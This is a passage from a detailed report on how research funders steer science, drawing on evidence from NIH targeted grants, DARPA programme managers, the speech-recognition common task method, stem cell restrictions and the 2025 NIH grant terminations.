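| The usual RFA premium, for laboratories that choose to apply | $32,000–$88,000 | $3–9 million | $13–35 million |
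| A move of one standard deviation by every laboratory | $1 million | $100 million | $400 million |

A sensible funder would start with the first row. Among 140,000 scientists there may well be 100 laboratories close to the topic, and they can identify themselves by answering an open call. The second row matters when a topic is so new that hardly anyone is close to it, or when the funder wants far more laboratories than the nearby subjects contain. Even then it is only a guide, because Myers estimated the price from calls of a few million dollars each, and a much larger programme might change what scientists expect of a topic's future.

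Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset their extra cost. Azoulay and Li take his results as a reason to direct money for new areas to younger scientists, whose interests are less fixed. In the period Myers studied, however, new investigators submitted a smaller share of the NIH's RFA applications than of its open ones (about 20 per cent against 26 per cent in his productivity analysis).

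### What the winners did afterwards

Myers tested whether the grants changed scientists' research by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. So the money paid for some research on the topic that would not otherwise have happened.

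He has given conflicting accounts of how long this lasted. In the 2019 essay he wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, but in the 2024 slides he says the redirections persist. The published analysis follows scientists for only five years after the award, barely longer than a typical grant, so he may mean only that the change lasted through that period. It is not safe to assume that winners will stay with a topic after the money ends.

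A Swedish study raises doubts about whether grant money itself causes scientists to change topic. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examined 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018. It measured how closely scientists' publications matched the text of each call, and compared winners, losers and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no faster than losers. The lack of a shift was most striking among men and junior scientists.

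Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing an application may itself change a scientist's plans. Applicants read up on the subject and find collaborators, and some who lose continue with other money or a smaller version of the project. If so, a call influences many more people than it pays for. Another explanation is that people applied because they were already moving toward the topic, in which case the call did little more than identify them. Matching applicants with similar non-applicants cannot rule this out, because intentions don't appear in a publication record. Myers's comparison better isolates the effect of the money, because his winners and losers had all chosen to apply and budget limits unrelated to their proposals affected who won. The Swedish calls may also have worked less well than the American ones.

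### Where the money ends up

Even if scientists do exactly what a funder asked, their results may be useful for something else. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues traced this in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), which Myers summarises in his slides. They divided NIH research into small areas, each combining a disease, a type of science and a year, such as the genetics of Alzheimer's disease in a given year. They then linked grants to publications, and publications to the company patents that cited them.

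The NIH may favour areas that are about to produce results anyway, so the study used an oddity in the agency's rules. Review panels score applications, but institutes fund them by rank. One of two equally good applications can therefore be funded and the other rejected, depending on what each happens to be ranked against, and some areas receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise.

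An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to about 2.3 more company patents. Companies did not patent less in other areas, so the funding seems to have added to private research without displacing it. About half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the NIH had paid to study. At that rate, $100 million for one disease would lead to about 23 more patents, 11 or 12 of them for that disease.

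Azoulay and Li trace the leukaemia drug Gleevec, for example, to 1960s grants on the genetics of cancer and 1980s grants on vascular disease. Such spillovers are good for society as a whole, but less welcome to a patients' group that has lobbied for money for one disease, or to any funder who needs one subject to advance faster than its neighbours. Patents are also a narrow measure, since they miss better surgery, public health advice and anything else that companies can't own.

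### Biodefence after 2001

The NIH has also shifted its priorities on a much larger scale than a single RFA. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress raised the agency's biodefence budget from about $50 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. Most of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which invited proposals on a list of priority pathogens.

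In March 2005, more than 700 microbiologists protested in an open letter to the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, which the journal *Science* published. They said that the agency was diverting research from microbes of greater importance to public health, and they supported this with a count of the institute's grants:

| Subject of the grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bacteria on the bioweapons priority list | 33 | 497 |
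| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 |
| Harmless microbes used as laboratory models | 490 | 289 |

The second period is almost a year shorter than the first, which exaggerates the declines. They are 27 and 41 per cent by the letter's count, but only roughly 10 and 30 per cent per year of funding. The rise on the priority list is far too large for the difference in length to matter.

Zerhouni and Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, replied that the biodefence money was new. Congress had provided it because of the attacks and would not otherwise have given it to microbiology, so in their view the NIH had not taken money from other subjects. They also expected the research to help against infectious diseases in general.

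Both sides may have been right, because they were talking about different things. New money does not by itself increase the number of trained microbiologists. If a laboratory switches from tuberculosis to anthrax, tuberculosis research loses a laboratory even though its budget is intact. The grant counts are consistent with that kind of displacement but don't prove it, because they don't show whether individual researchers changed topics, and applications on other microbes could have fallen for other reasons.

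A later study, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010), did follow authors, using papers on anthrax and Ebola. After 2002 there were more papers a year and more authors, and new authors entered faster. But authors also left sooner than before, which did not happen among researchers on *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that the security laws did not cover. The number of papers per million dollars fell by a factor of two to five. Stricter security rules came with the money and made the work more expensive, so this fall is a poor estimate of how much rapid growth alone reduces papers per dollar. The study does show that a field can gain many new authors and still have trouble keeping them.

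### Alzheimer's disease after 2015

Funding for Alzheimer's disease rose by more and for longer. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias grew from about $630 million in 2015 to more than $3.5 billion in 2023, because Congress added money for it nearly every year. The agency's whole budget grew from about $30 billion to more than $45 billion over the same years, so the share spent on dementia research rose from about 2 per cent to nearly 8.

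Displacement is harder to see here than in biodefence because most other fields also received more money, and the dementia increase accounted for only about a fifth of the agency's growth. No one knows whether Congress would otherwise have given that money to other diseases or not appropriated it at all.

In addition to RFAs, the National Institute on Aging, which manages most of the money, set a more generous cutoff for dementia proposals in the open competition than for its other work. A proposal on ageing muscles could be rejected with a score that would have won a grant for one on dementia. From 2018 the NIH also offered supplements to scientists with grants on other subjects who would add an Alzheimer's component. Myers complained in 2019 that he knew of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change its focus. The supplements partly met that need by letting scientists try the subject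 without giving up their old one, which should cost much less than Myers's estimate for a whole new project.

Funding research on a disease leaves open which ideas about it scientists will pursue. Azoulay and Li write that for many years the NIH's Alzheimer's funding went mainly to one hypothesis, that clumps of a protein fragment called beta-amyloid kill neurons, and that work on inflammation and another protein, tau, suffered as a result. A larger Alzheimer's budget could have gone to more work on the same hypothesis, and Azoulay and Li think the alternatives might need a dedicated effort. They cite a precedent from 1958, when the NIH set up a review panel for genetics, then a young field. The panel's members also organised meetings and wrote standards for good work. Grant applications in genetics grew about tenfold over the next 20 years, although the field was growing for other reasons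 too.

### New research or new wording

A lower bar for one disease also gives every applicant a reason to mention it. A scientist who studies how cells clear away damaged proteins can truthfully describe the same experiments as basic cell biology or as Alzheimer's research. This can inflate the NIH's totals, because since 2008 the agency has compiled most of its disease spending figures with software that searches project descriptions for relevant terms. Some of the growth in Alzheimer's spending could therefore be the same kind of work described differently, and it's impossible to tell how much from the totals. The microbiologists' grant counts could be distorted in a similar way if applicants learned to mention anthrax.

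The closest thing to direct evidence is still the gap that Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues found between project descriptions and papers. They attribute this gap to limits on how far health research can change.

Myers's results make pure relabelling less likely for RFAs, since the winners' published papers moved towards the topic, and a scientist has less reason to flatter the funder in a paper than in a proposal. But his measure relies on the wording of abstracts, which authors also choose. A stricter test would be whether the winners began to cite different literature, as Hill and colleagues checked for COVID-19, or whether they bought different equipment and hired people with different training.

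## Programme managers and shared tests: DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, leaves most decisions about a programme to a single programme manager, whereas the NIH relies on review panels. The manager is often a scientist or engineer from a company or university and serves for three to five years. The manager picks a technical goal, looks for groups that might reach it, introduces them to each other, and can stop funding those that fall behind.

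After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the US government created DARPA in 1958 to prevent further technological surprises. It has always been small. In the 2000s it had a little over 100 staff, a budget of about $3 billion and no laboratories of its own.

### What a programme manager does

*Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010) is the closest study of these managers at work. Between 2006 and 2008, Fuchs interviewed about fifty people from DARPA, universities, start-ups and the five main makers of microprocessors, and checked their publications and patents for signs of earlier collaboration. The study follows four technologies for improving computer chips, all of which DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office supported at some point between 1992 and 2008.

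One manager's story about silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips, shows what the job was like in the 1990s. Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded the company Amberwave, had shown him that the material was feasible. Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles, then brought him a graph with two data points. The manager replied that two points didn't make a programme, so Woo faxed him a third the next day and received a small grant. The manager also telephoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM. Meyerson said that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and the manager gave him roughly $2 million.

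At that stage the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. DARPA then required them to present their work to each other at workshops. Fuchs thinks the workshops spread knowledge that would otherwise have stayed inside each institution, because Fitzgerald and Meyerson had never published or patented anything together and leading scientists tend to guard their early results. The grants also influenced other funders. A professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation usually provided a second wave of funding once DARPA had made an idea respectable. IBM began to invest in silicon-germanium itself, so DARPA could stop funding it.

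Managers could fund several approaches without knowing which would work. One manager paid IBM to develop thick films of silicon and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to develop thin ones, and both succeeded. Another persuaded his director to fund six groups by arguing that if he chose only four and they all failed, the two he left out might have succeeded.

In 2001 a new director, Tony Tether, tightened the terms of DARPA's funding. The share that went to university researchers fell by nearly half. Contracts now included "go/no-go" reviews, typically after six to nine months, and a group had to meet a technical target by then to continue. In a programme on using light to carry signals inside chips, for example, the teams, most of them led by large companies, had nine months to build working devices before they could start a two-year phase of designing networks. Computer scientists protested that the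 old DARPA was dead, but Fuchs found managers still collecting ideas, funding several groups and holding workshops. The main difference was that they now brought together competing companies instead of isolated academics. One professor who had been to such a workshop complained that the companies told each other their plans and were all doing the same thing.

Fuchs's interviews are good evidence of how managers try to steer a field, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Two of the four technologies had already reached commercial production when Fuchs chose them, and the study had no comparison group. IBM was working on silicon-germanium before the manager called, so DARPA may have sped up research that would have happened anyway.

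### Pierce and the end of money for machine translation

Government funders had abandoned research on machine translation and speech recognition before one programme manager revived both subjects.

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been paying for work on machine translation for about a decade. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired it. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), treated translation as a practical problem and concluded that the government did not need machines to solve it. Washington had more translators than work for them, and studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in a familiar field in 200 hours or less.

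Hutchins (1996) reviews the committee's other evidence in *ALPAC*. The Air Force's machine system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication, while outside translators could do it in 65. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon. Hutchins accepts that the translations were poor but thinks the committee made them look worse by comparing them with sentences from a 1954 demonstration of a system built to handle only a restricted set of sentences. He also thinks the committee's famous figure of $20 million for ten years of research is too high and $12 million to $13 million is more likely.

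The committee wanted some research on language and computers to continue. It recommended work on tools for human translators, and Pierce separately proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the scientific study of language with computers. He did so because people at the Academy feared that funders who read only the report would cut that subject too.

The US government stopped substantial funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, already found only a few American institutions with projects. But the report was only one cause. Hutchins notes that projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had finished before it appeared, and that others lasted into the 1970s.

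Pierce turned to speech in 1969, in a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?". He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his account, they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything certain from the result. He thought the subject attracted money the same way schemes for turning water into gasoline did.

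### A speech programme without an agreed test

The linguist Mark Liberman describes a funding winter from 1975 to 1986, when the US government paid for no research on machine translation or speech recognition, and he attributes it to Pierce. For speech, the dates suggest that Pierce was not the only cause, since DARPA began a large speech programme in 1971, two years after his letter and against the advice of a National Academy committee.

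According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the programme was to cost $3 million a year for five years, with another five to follow. Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to this goal and may have passed it. But nobody had worked out the details of the test when the programme began. Researchers and officials could not agree on whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA cancelled the second five years.

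The immediate cause of the gap in speech funding seems to have been a dispute over measurement. Pierce's attacks probably made such a dispute more dangerous, since funders give little benefit of the doubt to a field with a reputation for overselling its results.

Speech research continued without the government. IBM kept working on it, and in 1975 hired James and Janet Baker, who as students at Carnegie Mellon had been using statistics instead of rules of grammar to predict words. They later founded Dragon Systems, whose dictation software became a commercial success in 1997. A government speech programme in these years should therefore be compared with a smaller field, mostly inside companies, that was already using some of the methods that later prevailed.

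### Charles Wayne's common task

The National Research Council says DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984, whereas Liberman credits a programme manager named Charles Wayne with a restart in 1986. Both dates could be right if the funding returned first and Wayne introduced his way of using it later. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes tests that the researchers had begun planning in the autumn of 1986.

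To withstand Pierce's criticisms, Wayne built his programme around what became known as the common task method. DARPA and the researchers agreed in advance on a task and how to score it. Every group developed its system using the same recordings and transcripts. The National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplied new recordings for the test and scored everyone's output in the same way. The groups then met to explain what they had done before starting a new round.

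The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the correct transcript, S is the number the system replaced, D is the number it left out, and I is the number it added. Suppose a speaker says "the ship left the harbour at noon" and the system produces "a ship left harbour at noon today". It has replaced one word, left out one and added one, so the rate is 3/7, or 43 per cent.

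Many people disliked the idea. Engineers who agreed with Pierce said that measuring an impossible task would not make it possible, and some speech researchers felt they were back in first grade, being tested constantly. But researchers who had objected to official tests twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

They did so because the score made it much easier to find out whether an idea worked. Before, a researcher with a new way of modelling vowels might build a whole system around it, demonstrate it on favourable examples and then argue with people who had used other examples. With shared recordings and a fixed scoring method, the researcher could change one part of a program, run it again and keep the change if the error rate fell. Programmers call this hill climbing, and it lets a group accumulate many improvements too small to notice in a demonstration. At the next meeting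 everyone learned which groups had done best and how. The National Research Council reports that all the participants then quickly adopted the most successful techniques.

The scores were useful to Wayne too, because he could show officials a chart of falling error rates. He was also good at finding out which parts of the government could use the research. DARPA programmes typically last about five years, but speech and language research had almost continuous government funding for three decades.

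Some groups, including AT&T, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI, took part in the evaluations without money from DARPA. Recording and transcribing hours of speech is expensive, so the data alone were a good reason to join. A neutral tester's score was also more convincing to an employer or another funder than a group's own claims, and groups that stayed away would learn about the best methods late. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, Liberman (2018) gives the frequent meetings as much importance as the data, because they created a research community across organisations and countries.

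This way of influencing researchers is much cheaper than the NIH grants that Myers studied. But the comparison is too favourable to DARPA, because the unpaid groups were already interested in speech and language, and the tests changed their methods more than their subject.

Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that computational linguistics papers seldom had a section evaluating their results in the early 1990s, and that ten years later it was unusual for a paper to lack one. Over the same period, researchers moved from writing grammar rules by hand to training statistical models on large collections of text and speech.

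It is hard to say how much of this was Wayne's doing. According to a summary of their article by the AAAI, a professional association for AI, Liberman and Wayne credit DARPA's ambitious numerical targets, its steady funding and the common task method. They also mention larger datasets and much faster computers, which would have favoured statistical methods in any case, as IBM's early work also suggests.

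### What a score can miss

Kenneth Church helped bring statistical methods back into the study of language, and he has since become a critic of what followed. He writes that he and his colleagues had only wanted room for their own kind of work, but they succeeded so well that there was little room left for anything else. Church and Hestness complain that reviewers now judge papers by their numbers and care less about whether anyone understands why a method works. They also describe a large gap between how systems score on academic tests and how they perform on the tasks that sponsors want done.

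A score can also stop being informative. Church and Hestness give the example of labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb and so on. Human judges disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the computer, so by this measure the computer is as good as a person. But the computer makes some errors that no person would, and the test counts them the same as reasonable differences of opinion. There is a similar dispute about whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety.

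The National Research Council thought shared tests might have narrowed the range of approaches in speech research, and reported that critics saw the tests as part of DARPA's retreat from basic science. When every group copies the winner, an approach that needs five years to become competitive has little chance.

Supporters of the method have two good replies. First, Church and Hestness themselves think the field is better off with tests, because without them reviewers favoured papers from their own school of thought and personalities counted for more than facts. Funders can also change a test that becomes too narrow, for instance by asking for systems that handle an unfamiliar language or learn from very little data. Second, no other kind of language programme could have won funding in the United States in the mid-1980s, so the realistic alternative was no programme at all. This second reply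 is persuasive for 1986 but much less so for later decades, when the field had plenty of money and could have afforded more variety.

### Strategic Computing

The 1984 funding for speech research came from Strategic Computing, a much bigger DARPA programme that missed its main goal of machine intelligence. DARPA launched the programme in 1983, partly in response to a Japanese plan to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. It planned to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software together, and to use three military projects to drive the research: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

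The plan needed each layer of technology to be ready in time for the one above it, and the AI software was not. The vehicle could follow a road slowly, but shadows and changing light confused its vision system. Much of the software was to be expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called such systems "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. In the late 1980s new managers at DARPA cut back the AI work, and the emphasis moved to high-performance computing.

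Strategic Computing left behind faster parallel computers, a Carnegie Mellon group that kept working on self-driving vehicles, and the revived speech research. DARPA ran the vehicle and speech projects in the same years, so programme managers alone cannot explain why speech did so much better. Speech researchers had a task that they could score on its own and that many groups could attempt in parallel. The vehicle project had to solve several problems at once, and one contractor had to fit the pieces together.

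### Explainable AI and current work on reliability

In 2017 DARPA began a four-year programme on explainability, a property of AI that matters for safety. Neural networks often give correct answers without reasons that a person can follow. The Explainable AI programme, managed by David Gunning and later Matt Turek, paid about a dozen teams to build systems that users could understand and judge when to trust.

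The programme had no equivalent of the word error rate. An explanation can satisfy a user and still be wrong about how the system reached its answer, and a good explanation for an engineer may be useless to a soldier. The teams therefore ran their own experiments with users, more than 12,000 people in all. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning, Turek and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. They also reported that explanations improved users' performance when the task was hard enough to need them, but could harm it when they took too much effort to interpret.

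The programme left a public software toolkit, methods for testing explanations on users and a widely used name, "explainable AI". The name makes the programme's effect on the field hard to measure, because researchers had worked on interpretable models long before 2017 and some of them presumably adopted it for the same work. Deep learning was also spreading quickly into medicine and finance, where people wanted reasons for decisions, so the topic would probably have grown without DARPA.

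DARPA's work on AI reliability in 2025 and 2026 includes AI Quantified, which aims to find mathematical guarantees of what a system can and cannot do. Another programme, SABER, is meant to create a team that attacks the military's own AI systems to find their weaknesses before an enemy does. Both programmes concern reliability in military use, which overlaps with AI safety research, but a weapon can work exactly as its commander intends and still be unsafe for other people.

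### Judging DARPA by more than its successes

Admirers of DARPA usually begin with the internet and the personal computer. Their list, like Sarewitz's, leaves out the programmes that led nowhere. An employee of one established computer company told Fuchs that most of its laboratories' DARPA-funded work had never produced anything of commercial value. Fuchs suggests that researchers study how managers deal with technologies that no company or military service takes up.

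Managers reply that they expect many projects to fail and fund several approaches for that reason, so a list of failures alone would not show that the method is bad. To judge the method, we would need to know whether its successes justify the total cost and whether spending the money another way would have produced more of them.

There is little quantitative evidence on either point. *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, a preliminary paper by Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025), tests the narrower question of whether programme managers use their inside knowledge well. They obtained records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 through freedom of information requests and matched them to patents and military contracts. They call a company or university "connected" if a programme manager used to work or study there. For example, Kitware, a software company, became connected in 2018, when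 it received money for a project run by a former employee.

Connected organisations received about 28 per cent more funding a year than others, but they also achieved more with it, which suggests that the extra funding was not simply favouritism. When the manager had a background in industry, connected organisations applied for 6 to 11 per cent more patents related to the project, and these patents received 25 to 35 per cent more citations. Connected organisations still did better in general after adjusting for their earlier patents and DARPA funding. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that organisations that became connected partway through another project did no better than others on that project. This suggests that managers know which particular work a former employer is good at.

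The results are encouraging for the programme-manager model, with some reservations. The extra money could account for some of the extra patents, since the main comparison does not adjust for the size of the current grant. Patent counts also leave out secret military work, although connected organisations also won more defence contracts. The 20 largest recipients received about half of DARPA's money without producing more patents than the rest, so the agency may be favouring big contractors even if individual managers choose well.

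Ebrahimi and colleagues compare DARPA's grantees only with each other. They would like to see a comparison with grantees of a career civil servant awarding the same kind of funding. A comparison with grantees funded through a review panel would be just as useful to a funder deciding how to redirect a field, ideally with similar projects randomly assigned to a panel or a manager.

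## Taking money away: stem cells, interrupted grants and the cuts of 2025

When a DARPA programme manager stops funding a group that has fallen behind, the money can go to another group with the same goal. Governments have also withdrawn money to shrink a whole line of work because they considered it immoral, wasteful or, as with some American virus experiments in 2014, dangerous. Such a cut affects everyone who depended on the money, not only those who choose to apply, as with a targeted grant. It may therefore seem more powerful, but the funder has little control over what the researchers do next. They may find another funder, go abroad, change subject, describe the same work differently or leave research.

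### The 2001 limit on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or so cell types, so doctors hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. They were controversial because obtaining them meant destroying embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. He used money from a company because Congress had barred federal agencies from funding research that created or destroyed embryos.

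In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal agencies could fund research on existing stem cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing), but not on new ones. States, companies and donors could still fund work on new lines. The policy led to the first federal grants for this research, but many scientists had expected better terms. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, making those lines a poor basis for treatments. Anyone who also wanted to study newer lines had to raise private money and keep a separate laboratory for them. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because these arrangements took so much time.

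Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the United States lost. They used RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, as a comparison because it was also an American breakthrough of 1998 and scientists considered it about as important, but no new policy restricted it. For each year, they counted how many US and foreign papers cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. If American work lagged behind foreign work by more in stem cells than in RNA interference, they attributed the difference to the policy and the uncertainty around it.

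Overall, US output was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Output had already fallen by about half in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and research usually takes six months or more to reach print. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 election had discouraged people, which would mean that a funder can shrink a field before deciding anything.

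Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only in part. Rich universities could find other money. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but did not keep falling. States also helped, but the first to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so in December 2005, too late to explain how the recovery began.

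Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant overall effect. The US share of the 1,847 papers they counted on these cells up to 2010 was 34 per cent, the same as for RNA interference. This result conflicts less with that of Furman and colleagues than it seems. Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, but only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the total mostly reflects years in which the US had begun to recover. It is a better guide to where the field ended up than the figures of Furman and colleagues, which better show what happened on the way.

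The size of the early fall is less certain. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, the American shortfall appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust this comparison because scientists could easily move from embryonic cells to the other kinds. But such moves would have made the shortfall look larger, so they don't explain why it appeared in only those two years. Either the policy also discouraged related research, or the US was falling behind in stem cells for other reasons.

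The policy moved research within the country more clearly than it reduced the total. States provided $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on these cells in 2008. Publications rose quickly in the states that had begun funding early and fell in those that never did. Bush had most wanted to keep federal money away from the creation of new cell lines, but Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that this work fell by only about 6 per cent relative to other American work on embryonic stem cells. Americans often did it with foreign partners. Countries such as Germany and France, which restricted the research itself, fell much further behind.

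### What a gap of a few weeks does

A laboratory can lose people even when its funder intends to keep paying. The NIH's standard research grant, the R01, lasts four or five years, after which the scientist in charge can apply to renew it. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied only grants that the NIH renewed. In about a fifth of them, the new money arrived more than 30 days after the old money ran out, often because Congress had passed the budget late or the scientist had needed a second attempt to satisfy reviewers.

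Tham and colleagues used university payment records to identify everyone who worked in these laboratories, and tax and census records to follow what happened to them. They compared people whose laboratories had a funding gap with those whose laboratories did not, before and after the renewal date. Their main sample was about 4,200 people in laboratories with only one R01.

After a funding gap, members of an interrupted laboratory were 3 percentage points more likely to have no earnings in the United States, an increase of about 40 per cent. The effect lasted for at least five years. It was twice as large for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points, and Tham and colleagues found no effect for faculty. About half of those who stopped working in the US because of a gap, or one or two in every hundred members of an interrupted laboratory, seem to have left the country for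 good, since they were not found in the 2020 census. People who stopped working in the US also became 90 per cent less likely to publish in a given year.

Funding gaps had no apparent effect on laboratories with two or more R01s, presumably because they could pay salaries from another grant. This makes it more likely that the missing money caused the departures. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One laboratory head recalled that a technician had already started another job by the time the money came.

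The study did not include deliberate cuts, but its results are relevant to them. The people who might have continued the work are the first to leave, while the professor who chose the topic stays. A funder who tries to end a line of work may therefore drive out the next generation of researchers long before the field's leaders change their minds.

### Investigations that reached bystanders

Researchers may also change course because they fear losing money. In 2018 the NIH began investigating hundreds of American scientists, mostly over undisclosed foreign support, and about 90 per cent of the cases involved China. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a study of the effects by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and others. They compared US scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had done so in other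 foreign countries.

In 2019 and 2020 the first group published 1.9 per cent less than the second, relative to earlier years, and citations to their papers fell by 7.1 per cent. The decline appeared both among scientists with NIH funding and among those without it, who had no NIH grant to lose. It was sharper among scientists of Asian descent. In interviews, some scientists who had not been investigated said they had changed topics because they felt they had to choose between American money and Chinese collaborators.

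The fall in papers is small, and the pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries. The interviews covered only 12 people. But the NIH was enforcing a disclosure rule and had not asked anyone to change topic, so any such effect, however small, was a side effect of enforcement.

### The terminations of 2025

The NIH terminated fewer than six grants early between 2012 and January 2025, according to a Supreme Court dissent cited in the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). Between February and August 2025 it terminated 2,291. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues put the total value of these grants at $5.08 billion, of which $2.45 billion was unspent (*How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, 2026). The agency froze another 1,534.

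Other totals differ, mainly because some include frozen grants and some leave out grants that the NIH later restored. Grant Witness, a volunteer project, counts every grant that the agency ever terminated or froze. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported that this total had reached nearly 5,800 by August 2026. Court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of those grants, but universities were still missing more than $500 million.

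Ginexi (2026, *Ginexi Written Testimony*) told Congress that the cuts had fallen most heavily on infectious diseases, vaccines and health disparities (differences in health between social groups), and that 383 clinical trials had lost grants. But many grants were cut for reasons unrelated to their topic. More than a quarter of the terminated grants in Oliveira's data belonged to Harvard, one of several universities that the administration accused of tolerating antisemitism. A cancer researcher there could lose a grant because of that dispute.

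Waldman (2025) reported in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that in June 2025 a federal judge called the terminations "void and illegal" and ordered the NIH to restore some of the grants. In August the Supreme Court left in place the judge's ruling against the directives behind the terminations but suspended the part that undid them. Winning in court did not always bring the money back. Tara McKay of Vanderbilt University, who studies ageing among gay and transgender people in the South, learned that the NIH would restore her grant but later found out there was no actual money, according to CASW's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025).

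Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers, but their data don't establish this because they did not compare the terminated grants with the ones the NIH left alone. Full professors held 1,044 of the terminated grants, assistant professors 251 and doctoral students 279. They also say that women's grants had a larger share of their money left to lose, but by their own figures women lost 42 per cent of the value of their grants and men lost 52 per cent. The number of students affected is still a concern because few of them have a second grant to fall back on.

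### Changing topic, changing words or leaving

Surveys suggest that laboratories lost people quickly. The news site STAT surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH grantees, of whom 35 per cent said that all their funding had returned after the initial cuts and 27 per cent that none had, according to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026). Partnership to End Addiction (2026) describes what seems to be the same survey and reports that more than a quarter of respondents had laid off laboratory members. ITIF (2026) reports that 13 per cent of STAT's respondents said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries. Grantees with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and tighter immigration rules also drove people away, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the cuts.

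It is harder to tell how many researchers changed topic. Rebecca Fielding-Miller, who surveyed 941 scientists with terminated grants, worries that those "unable or unwilling to 'pivot'" will drop out of research, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026). The pivot penalty makes this plausible, but the survey does not measure how many drop out.

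The best evidence on topics comes from grants that continued. In March 2025 the NIH told its staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from projects that did not otherwise support such activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, compared the summaries of 37,790 continuing grants before and after. The NIH's spending software uses these summaries to categorise projects. Among projects it had counted as minority health research, 99.4 per cent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category the next year. Only 15.7 per cent did when the new summary no longer named any racial or ethnic group, although the projects kept their funding.

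Some of this was relabelling, but applicants had a reason to delete words rather than add them, so the official count is too low. But when reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 such projects, 49 had also rewritten their aims or other parts of the study, and only 20 had changed the wording alone. Clinical trial records, which the edits did not touch, changed less. Trials that named the population in their entry rules were somewhat more likely to drop it when the summary had dropped it, but the numbers were small. Xie and colleagues conclude that the edited record cannot show whether the research itself changed.

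Careful wording did not protect grants on every subject. The NIH terminated, at least temporarily, 47 per cent of the grants that named sexual and gender minorities, compared with 5 per cent of all grants.

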